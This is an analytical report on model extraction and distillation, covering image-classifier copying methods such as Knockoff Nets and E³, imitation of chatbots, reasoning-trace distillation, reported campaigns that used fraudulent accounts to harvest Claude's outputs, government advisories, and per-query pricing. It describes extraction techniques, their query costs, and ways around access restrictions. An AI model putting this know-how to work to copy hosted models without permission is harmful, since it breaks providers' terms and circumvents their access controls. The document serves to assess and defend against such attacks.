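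A reviewer needs three scores on the same test to judge the result: the target's, and the surrogate's before and after it trained on the target's answers. Suppose the target scores 90% and the trained surrogate scores 80%. If the surrogate started at 40%, it gained 40 points from training on the answers, but if it started at 78%, it gained only 2.

### Image classifiers

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumed that the copier knew nothing about the target's architecture, its training data or what its categories meant. The copier sent the target ordinary photographs from public collections and fine-tuned a pretrained network on the probabilities it returned. The paper reported a reasonable imitation of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

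Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) to test how serious the threat was. They sent each target 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. The targets and surrogates all started from the same pretrained design, ResNet-34.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept in *Knockoff Nets* |
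|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% | 96% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% | 89% |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% | 82% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% | not tested |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% | not tested |

In both papers, the copy of the retinal-scan model was the worst. ImageNet contains nothing like these scans, so the model's outputs on ImageNet photographs probably revealed little about how it grades disease. But ImageNet also has no categories that match the traffic-sign model's, and the copy of that model kept 97% of the original's accuracy. A provider of a specialised model can't assume that public images will be useless to a copier.

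Atli and colleagues found that the copies got worse when the service returned only a label, when the photographs were less varied, and when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. In the earlier experiments on unknown architectures, a large enough surrogate usually avoided most of the decline caused by a mismatched architecture. The copies improved when the copier had images from the same source as the target's training data. The attack therefore depended on a good pretrained model and suitable images, both of which the copier had to get elsewhere.

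A competitor able to copy a model could also consider training its own. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers had exaggerated how much copying saves. A copier with suitable images saves only the cost of labelling them, and often needs as many as the provider used. Without suitable images, a copier has to make or find substitutes, and the popular methods for this used millions of queries and long training runs. Some also required more expertise than training a model from scratch.

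Zhu and colleagues then developed a cheaper method, E³. The table compares it with earlier methods that also worked without images from the target's own task. The target was a ResNet-18 network that classified the small CIFAR-10 pictures with 94.97% accuracy. The last column shows the cost of the queries at Amazon's old price of $1,300 per million.

| Method | Source of the images | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Cost of queries |
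|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | A second network invents them | 20 million | 40.6% | $26,000 |
| IDEAL | A second network invents them | 250,000 | 65.2% | $325 |
| SPSG | Altered public photographs | 5 million | 88.1% | $6,500 |
| Marich | Selected public photographs | 100,000 | 90.7% | $130 |
| E³ | Selected public photographs | 100,000 | 94.4% | $130 |

E³ selects photographs from ImageNet categories whose names are close in meaning to the target's, which takes no queries at all. It does most of its training on reduced images and finishes at full size, which saves computing. It also makes better use of the probabilities. Suppose the target gives a picture 98% for cat, 1.5% for dog and 0.5% for lorry. The surrogate would learn mainly "cat", although the other two numbers also show that the picture looks more like a dog than a lorry. E³ replaces each probability pᵢ with

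pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where a larger τ brings the numbers closer together. With τ = 4, the three become 62%, 22% and 17%, and the smaller ones have a real influence on training. Earlier work on extraction had ignored this step, because researchers assumed it required the target's internal scores. Zhu and colleagues showed that the published probabilities are enough.

The result does not carry over fully to other tasks, because ImageNet's dozens of dog breeds and many kinds of vehicle make it unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower categories, E³ reached 72.3% against the target's 77.3%. When the copier had images of the right kind, 50,000 queries produced a copy that scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the target. But the CIFAR-10 training set contains only 50,000 images, so the copier avoided little more than the work of labelling them.

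For an image service, the threat was therefore real but narrow. The queries were cheap, and the value of copying depended on how expensive the labels would otherwise have been. A radiologist's labels cost far more than an untrained person's, but medical scans are also harder to obtain.

### Language models that copied a style

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, one of the first well-known imitations of a commercial chatbot. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the team preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

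That seemed to show that $600 could buy something close to a leading model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of several sizes on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and other abilities that the imitation data did not specifically cover, the models barely improved on their starting scores, and adding more imitation data hardly helped. Starting from a larger pretrained model helped much more.

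The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. They answered fluently, confidently and in a sensible order, and the raters often missed their factual mistakes. A small model can learn this style from a few thousand examples because every answer shows it. But each answer contains only a few facts, so even 52,000 answers leave out most of what a large model knows.

The paper found one exception. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers to one narrow kind of question got better at answering that kind. A provider whose customers pay for one narrow skill therefore had more to fear from this sort of imitation than one selling a general assistant. A reviewer in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that a copy of a general assistant was a poor substitute, even if it sounded like the original.

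### What reasoning traces changed

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. Reasoning traces gave copiers more useful material than bare answers because they show the teacher's method as well as its result, as in the earlier greatest-common-divisor example. A copier can also check the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem and discard traces that end in a wrong answer.

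*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, shows how few traces can be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models, which still returned its reasoning at the time. On a 30-problem American mathematics contest, the model's score rose from 8 problems to 15. One thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so fine-tuning presumably taught the model to work through a problem at length before answering, using mathematics it had mostly learned already.

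Larger sets of traces produced better students. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that large-scale reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47.0% on the same contest, while fine-tuning the same base model on about 800,000 examples from R1 brought it to 72.6%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had access to every trace, so an outsider might not have done as well. Still, the comparison shows that a small model can gain more from training on a strong model's reasoning traces than from large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

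*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes an Anthropic test of how much Claude's full reasoning helps someone distilling the model. The company trained student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the model has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The difference of 8.6 percentage points, or 43 problems, is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems, although scores also vary between training runs.

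许's account does not give the student's score before training, and the meaning of the experiment depends on it:

| If the student started at | Gain from summaries | Gain from full reasoning | Share of the gain lost by using summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8 points | 40.4 points | 21% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 42% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 83% |

These starting scores are hypothetical. In the first row, distillation from summaries is still a serious threat, and in the last it is barely worth doing. The two published scores show that training on full reasoning works better than training on summaries, but not how much of the student's performance came from Claude.

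OpenAI reports a similar advantage. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an experiment from the company's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. O'Shei gives no scores.

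Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after further reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current services improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. The two findings can both be right. OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning, and more of it may make up for what a summary leaves out. The paper's data may also have been closer to the real reasoning than OpenAI's summaries were. Either way, comparing students straight after distillation may overstate how much a well-funded rival loses when it can't see the traces.

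### When a teacher beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when it makes sense to learn from a teacher at all. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text, and measured each model's cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For ordinary training, cross-entropy L follows a formula

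L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part no model can remove, because text is never entirely predictable. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Larger models and more text both reduce L, by less and less each time.

For distillation, the formula starts with the teacher's cross-entropy and adds a term for how well the student can imitate the teacher. The teacher's size and training data matter only through its cross-entropy, so two teachers with the same cross-entropy are equally useful, even if one is much larger.

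To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers count the teacher's computing as well as the student's. For a student with Nₛ parameters that learns from Dₛ tokens, and a teacher with Nₜ parameters that trained on Dₜ tokens, the total is roughly

6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

The first term is the computation needed to train the student, the second is for running the teacher to produce its probabilities, and the third is for training the teacher. Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 10 billion on 100 billion tokens, and the teacher was trained on 200 billion. The terms are then 1.8 × 10²¹, 2 × 10²¹ and 12 × 10²¹ operations. The same total could train the student without a teacher on almost 880 billion tokens. If the teacher already exists and its training isn't counted, the remaining computation could train the student without a teacher on only about 210 billion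 tokens.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or will be used for more than one student, and only up to a certain amount of data or computing, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training does at least as well, because the student can learn from the text whatever it could have learned from the teacher.

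A company that copies a hosted model doesn't have to train a teacher, because the provider has already paid for that. The copier pays only to query it, at a price that includes the provider's margin. But the students in the experiments received the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and the leading services now return only text. The experiments also covered pretraining, where ordinary text is plentiful. Copiers more often use the answers to train a model that is already pretrained, for tasks such as fixing software or solving physics problems. Good worked examples of those tasks are scarce, so the copier is more likely to be below the threshold, where a teacher helps.

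The paper also confirms an effect called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, the student gets better up to a point and then gets worse, because a very good teacher produces predictions that a weak student can't reproduce. The gap depends on how well each model can learn as well as its size. The provider's flagship may therefore not be the best teacher for a small model.

### How much of a rival's ability comes from the answers

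Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes to the strongest models. Ben Thompson of Stratechery wrote that laboratories were now using distillation during reinforcement learning and that it was becoming more important. Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, replied in August 2026 in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that distillation's contribution is shrinking.

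According to Lambert, developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on prompts with good answers, typically about a million of them. A stronger model's answers are useful here, especially if they include the reasoning, because the student first learns from them how to work through a problem. The developers then have the model generate its own answers, keep the good ones and train on those. Extensive reinforcement learning follows, and Lambert thinks it now accounts for a larger share of the final performance than it used to. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude because they picked up the phrase during fine-tuning. That is evidence that they trained on Claude's text, but, like Alpaca's fluent manner, it doesn't show how much ability they gained.

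Lambert doubts that rivals use the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning, because it would be too expensive and models grade unreliably. Cost may be the weaker objection. Reading ten million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $2 million at $10 per million input tokens, the price of the Fable model before 5.2, and a large laboratory could afford that. Unreliable grading is harder to fix by spending more. Model graders also add little where a program can check the answer.

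Some published results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve a model a good deal without a better teacher. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model the company made by giving Moonshot's Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning.

| Coding benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2, after more reinforcement learning | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
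| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

Cognition's training added 4.5 to 5.8 points on each test, although Moonshot had already put Kimi K3 through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. That was enough for SWE-2 to match, pass or come within a point of Fable 5.1 on the first three benchmarks, but it still scored less than half as much as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4. The results don't settle the dispute, because they don't show how Kimi K3 acquired the ability it had before Cognition trained it.

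Other results favour distillation. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on the 2024 mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time, while a second round of distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours. In that round, the student wrote its own attempts and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. This method, called on-policy distillation, corrects the student's own mistakes.

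The most efficient form of distillation is less useful to a customer of a closed service, because the teacher has to return probabilities for text the student wrote. Alibaba used its own model as the teacher, and anyone can do the same with an open model. In 2025, Microsoft researchers proposed a version that needs only the teacher's text and trains a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. For now, though, the method works best when the developer has the teacher's weights.

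Anthropic complains that distillation saves a rival time and money, while Lambert argues about which stage of training adds most to the final score. Both could be right, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves each hard problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and training allows 64 attempts per problem. Training will produce a correct solution to fewer than 1% of the problems, and the model will learn almost nothing from the rest. If fine-tuning on another model's answers raises its success rate to one attempt in 20, training will produce a correct solution to about 96% of them. Reinforcement learning may then supply most of the improvement, even though it could hardly have begun without the other model's answers.

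Lambert similarly allows that distillation is likely to be very useful when a model enters a field where it has little ability. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. More answers from someone else's model should matter less in a field where the rival's model already succeeds fairly often.

The gain also depends on the volume of answers and the computing available to train on them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. In an earlier Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic reported could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens. But Lambert warns that quantity is a crude measure,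 because outputs from some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse.

In a later article, Lambert adds that the best teacher is often not the strongest model. The developers of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest teachers available. A smaller model was often better, for reasons nobody could predict. The capacity gap may be part of the explanation, although the format and reasoning style of a teacher's answers could matter as well. A copier therefore has to test several teachers, which adds to the cost of the answers.

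A rival can usually learn from other models too, so the provider's answers matter only for what they add beyond those alternatives. If a rival could reach 78% on some test by training on an open model's answers and 80% by training on the provider's, the provider's answers added two points, however low the rival started. A model only slightly better than the best open one is therefore a poor target for copying. The provider has most to lose when its model can do something that no open model can, because a rival then has no other model to learn it from.

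## Checking the estimate against reported distillation campaigns

Researchers choose the student, the teacher and the test in a distillation experiment. Since 2025, American providers and government agencies have reported that rival companies are distilling hosted models commercially and without permission. These reports help a reviewer judge whether rivals behave as the experiments predict, and on what scale.

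### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating a further 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, gives much larger counts.

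| Published | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
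| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Adding up the last column would count many exchanges twice, because the two Alibaba counts overlap. Of the 45 days covered by the June letter, 36 also fall in the May to July period.

The periods also differ in length, which distorts comparisons of the companies' totals. Alibaba's total for May to July is about 12 times DeepSeek's for July, but its daily rate was only about twice as high. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day over 92 days, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over 14 days.

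The earlier figures are also inconsistent. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that works on technology and national security, gives a total of 44.8 million for February and June, but the four company figures it lists sum to 45.35 million. Rounding is the likely cause, since the three February figures sum to 16.55 million and Anthropic reported them as "over 16 million".

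The reported exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest were closer to unauthorised resale than to copying. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic gives no count for those.

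Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February it said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans. Outsiders can't repeat this work because only Anthropic and its partners hold the account records it depends on.

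### What the rivals asked for

The reported targets fit the laboratory results fairly well. Anthropic lists coding, tool use, data analysis and reasoning as targets, and describes several companies going to considerable trouble to obtain Claude's full reasoning instead of the summaries Anthropic sells. Javaheri and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning can make up for missing reasoning traces, but companies very experienced in it apparently still wanted the traces.

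Rivals also seem to want the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. But rivals don't always end up using the strongest model. Zhipu tried to collect answers on computer security from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. These reports complicate Lambert's doubt that rivals use the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning. He had replied to the DeepSeek case in Interconnects that the accounts involved were too scattered for Claude to have served as a grader in a live training run. A company could more easily have Claude grade stored answers and then train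 on the best ones. A count of copied answers would miss this use of the provider's model.

Most of the counts in the table are large by laboratory standards. The s1 researchers needed only 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distil R1. A shortage of answers is therefore unlikely to limit these companies. They still have to find out which answers help, and their own models may already have most of the skills they are trying to copy.

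### Reports from other American sources

Other providers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is fewer than Alibaba averaged in two hours, but E³ needed the same number to copy a small image classifier almost perfectly, so a low query count doesn't by itself make an attack harmless.

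The White House took up the complaint in a memo of 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3.

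All of these accounts come from American companies or officials with an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in its February post that distillation makes them more necessary. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show Chinese organisations using American models' outputs to train domestic ones in increasingly sophisticated ways. Because the organisations wrote these documents themselves, they are better evidence of intent than a competitor's accusation. They can't confirm Anthropic's counts, and some of the uses they describe may have been small or purely academic.

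### The September advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the strongest claim so far in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through resellers and other indirect routes. They write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

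The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That reasoning is weak because the effort a company puts into collecting answers doesn't show how much its model learned from them. Lambert points out in Interconnects that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the student model's own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. Distillation could still be essential if it gives a model enough early successes to learn from, but that would have to be shown for each model.

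The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
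| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these could have helped to train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, but the advisory describes R1 only as "released in early 2025". Even if they did mean the updated versions, the stated period doesn't fit, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of the year.

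The error matters most for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from a December 2024 technical report, so at most four of the listed models, all OpenAI's, could have supplied data for the training it describes. DeepSeek may well have used OpenAI's answers, as OpenAI has long alleged. But the list as printed does not support the agencies' claim, and a reviewer should not cite it as evidence of what went into R1.

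The section on Moonshot lists gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without an OpenAI account, so its presence on the list is not a sign of unauthorised access.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report two days later offers little support for this. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It also describes Moonshot sending requests to Claude, but the vast majority of those in the ten-day sample went to Opus. The agencies may have unpublished evidence.

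The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of alleging that the government directed the campaigns.

### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, and none of the six companies in the advisory replied to such requests in September. A company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing, so its silence isn't an admission.

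Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the White House in July with a sarcastic post, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian noted that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and suggested that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

The timing is good evidence that Kimi K3 is not simply a copy of Fable, because nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs near the end of training. Fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens, as much as Olmo 3 used, would take at most 6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁰), or about 3.4 × 10²³ operations. Ten thousand chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could do that in about a day. Moonshot would also have had to collect the data beforehand and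 fit any further reinforcement learning and testing into the remaining days, so the claim is possible but not especially likely. The timing has no bearing on whether Moonshot had trained on older Claude models.

The Chinese government has replied more fully. The Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), citing the short interval between the two releases. It adds that the United States is applying a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models for their own research. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry repeated the charge after the advisory and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry also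 dismissed the claims as unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The comparison with American companies doesn't account for permission. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models under licences that allow others to build on them, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Still, some of the experts Shen quotes object to the word "theft" because nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Breaking a supplier's terms is a different wrong from stealing its property and has different remedies.

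A copied model can outperform its original, so the ministry's further argument, that some Chinese models already lead the world, doesn't rule out copying. One of the copies made with E³ scored slightly higher than its target. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus, and believes Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was therefore also wrong to say that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models.

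### How much the campaigns helped

Lambert expected the 150,000 exchanges in the February figures for DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. The Interconnects estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, at most a fifth of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Lambert guessed that a small team had been experimenting without much of the company knowing.

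The September figures weaken that argument considerably. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion. These totals probably overstate the amount of useful text. A coding agent resends much of the earlier conversation with each request, so the same text may be counted many times, and developers discard a lot of what they collect. Even so, DeepSeek's use of Claude was large enough that it could affect a model.

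The new numbers do not refute Lambert's broader view, which was that distillation is not a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories achieve after pretraining. Lambert also regards distillation partly as a substitute for chips, since a laboratory that has money but can't buy enough hardware can pay for another company's model to generate its data.

Kevin Xu (2026), in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, instead attributed distillation to a shortage of good data. American laboratories can pay specialist companies to have programmers and consultants write and check training examples. After visiting most of China's leading laboratories, Xu reported that China has no comparable industry, and that one team had tried local suppliers and found their data too poor. Xu expected independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to depend on distillation most, because Alibaba, Xiaomi and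 other large companies can draw on data from their other businesses.

That was in June 2026, before Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same three months. Xu had acknowledged that large companies might distil too, and Alibaba may need the answers less than Moonshot despite collecting more of them, because it has more money and more computers to train on. But a company's need for data is evidently a poor guide to how heavily it will use a rival's service.

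Xu also predicted that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. The evidence so far is hard to interpret. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That estimate doesn't cover the effect of losing distillation. If Moonshot's next model is late, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the delay each restriction caused, because the limits on computing and distillation will have arrived together.

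Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. All the figures except the last pair are approximate readings from a chart.

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| July 2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

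SCSP wants stronger protection for American models, but cautions that "convergence does not establish causation", because the scores don't show how much of the Chinese gains came from engineering and how much from copying. The timing strengthens that caution. The American lead shrank most before January 2025, but the agencies can confirm campaigns only from late 2024 onward. The lead then grew again during 2025, while the campaigns were under way. Still, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, or the lead might have grown faster without any copying.

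Sales are even harder to trace to copying. Chen and Li cite OpenRouter figures for the week ending 6 September, when Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4-preview was the most-used model, with 14.7 trillion tokens. Tencent is not among the companies that Anthropic or the agencies accuse, so a Chinese model can evidently attract heavy traffic without being a reported copy. Moonshot's sales are harder still to attribute, because some customers who thought they were using Kimi were getting answers from Claude, and may have kept paying because of those answers.

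### Putting the reports into an estimate

For a provider of a leading general-purpose model, the reports mainly change the estimated chance that a well-funded rival will try to copy it. In the earlier example, copying let a rival catch up seven months sooner, which cost the provider $140 million at $20 million a month. If the provider put the chance of a serious attempt at 20%, its expected loss was $28 million. After reading that seven laboratories had targeted Claude within eight months, it might reasonably raise that estimate to 90%, which would bring the expected loss to $126 million.

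The seven months saved is an assumption, and none of the reports measures the time saved. If copying saved the rival only one month, the expected loss would be $18 million. Anthropic states that distillation brought significant improvements in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores, and the student models it tested may have started from a lower level than its rivals' models. Only the rival could measure the time actually saved, by training its model once with the provider's answers and once without them.

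A company that sells a narrow service, such as sorting photographs or scoring loan applications, has less reason to raise its estimate. The reported campaigns all targeted large general models with skills that many companies want, and most of the accused were companies that already had the chips and engineers to use what they collected.

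## Setting prices when customers can copy the model

A provider that charges per query also sets what a copier pays for answers. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that copying undermines such a business when a customer can train a model on the service and then copy it for less than they would have paid to keep querying it. In 2016, BigML charged at least $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so the 1,150 queries that copied its German credit model cost only about $0.12 to $5.75.

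Copying a model also takes a programmer's time. If that time costs $500 and running the copied decision tree costs nothing, a customer paying $5 per 1,000 queries would recover the cost of copying after about 101,000 uses, while one paying $0.10 per 1,000 would need about 5 million. Lower query prices make a model less expensive to copy, but they also reduce how much a customer saves by using the copy.

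### When a customer copies for its own use

Tramèr and colleagues did not turn their point into a formula, but a simple one is easy to derive. Let p be the price of a query, c the cost of running the copy once, Q the number of queries needed to make the copy, and C the other costs of making it, such as computing and engineers' time. A customer who needs N answers pays pN without copying and Qp + C + cN with it. If p is greater than c, copying is cheaper when

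N > (Qp + C) / (p − c)

For example, a customer might copy an image service with 100,000 queries, the number E³ used on its small classifier. Besides the query fees, the customer would pay $2,000 to make the copy and $0.0002 per image to run it.

| Price per query | Charge for the copying queries | Uses at which copying breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0005 | $50 | about 6,833,000 |
| $0.001 | $100 | 2,625,000 |
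| $0.002 | $200 | about 1,222,000 |
| $0.01 | $1,000 | about 306,000 |

Doubling the price from $0.001 to $0.002 adds $100 to the cost of copying, but it also raises the saving on each later use from $0.0008 to $0.0018. The customer therefore recovers the cost in less than half as many uses. The break-even point can also be written as

N = Q + (Qc + C) / (p − c)

Here p appears only in the denominator, so raising the price always lowers N. But N stays above Q at any price, because a customer with fewer than Q uses would spend more on the queries needed to copy the model than on the answers it needs.

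The query charge deters copying even less if the customer's normal work already produces suitable answers. The customer can save those answers and train on them, which removes the extra charge and lowers the break-even point at $0.001 from 2,625,000 uses to 2,600,000. Returning less information with each answer is a better deterrent if it makes the copier send more queries. With 10 million queries instead of 100,000, the break-even point at $0.001 would be 15 million uses.

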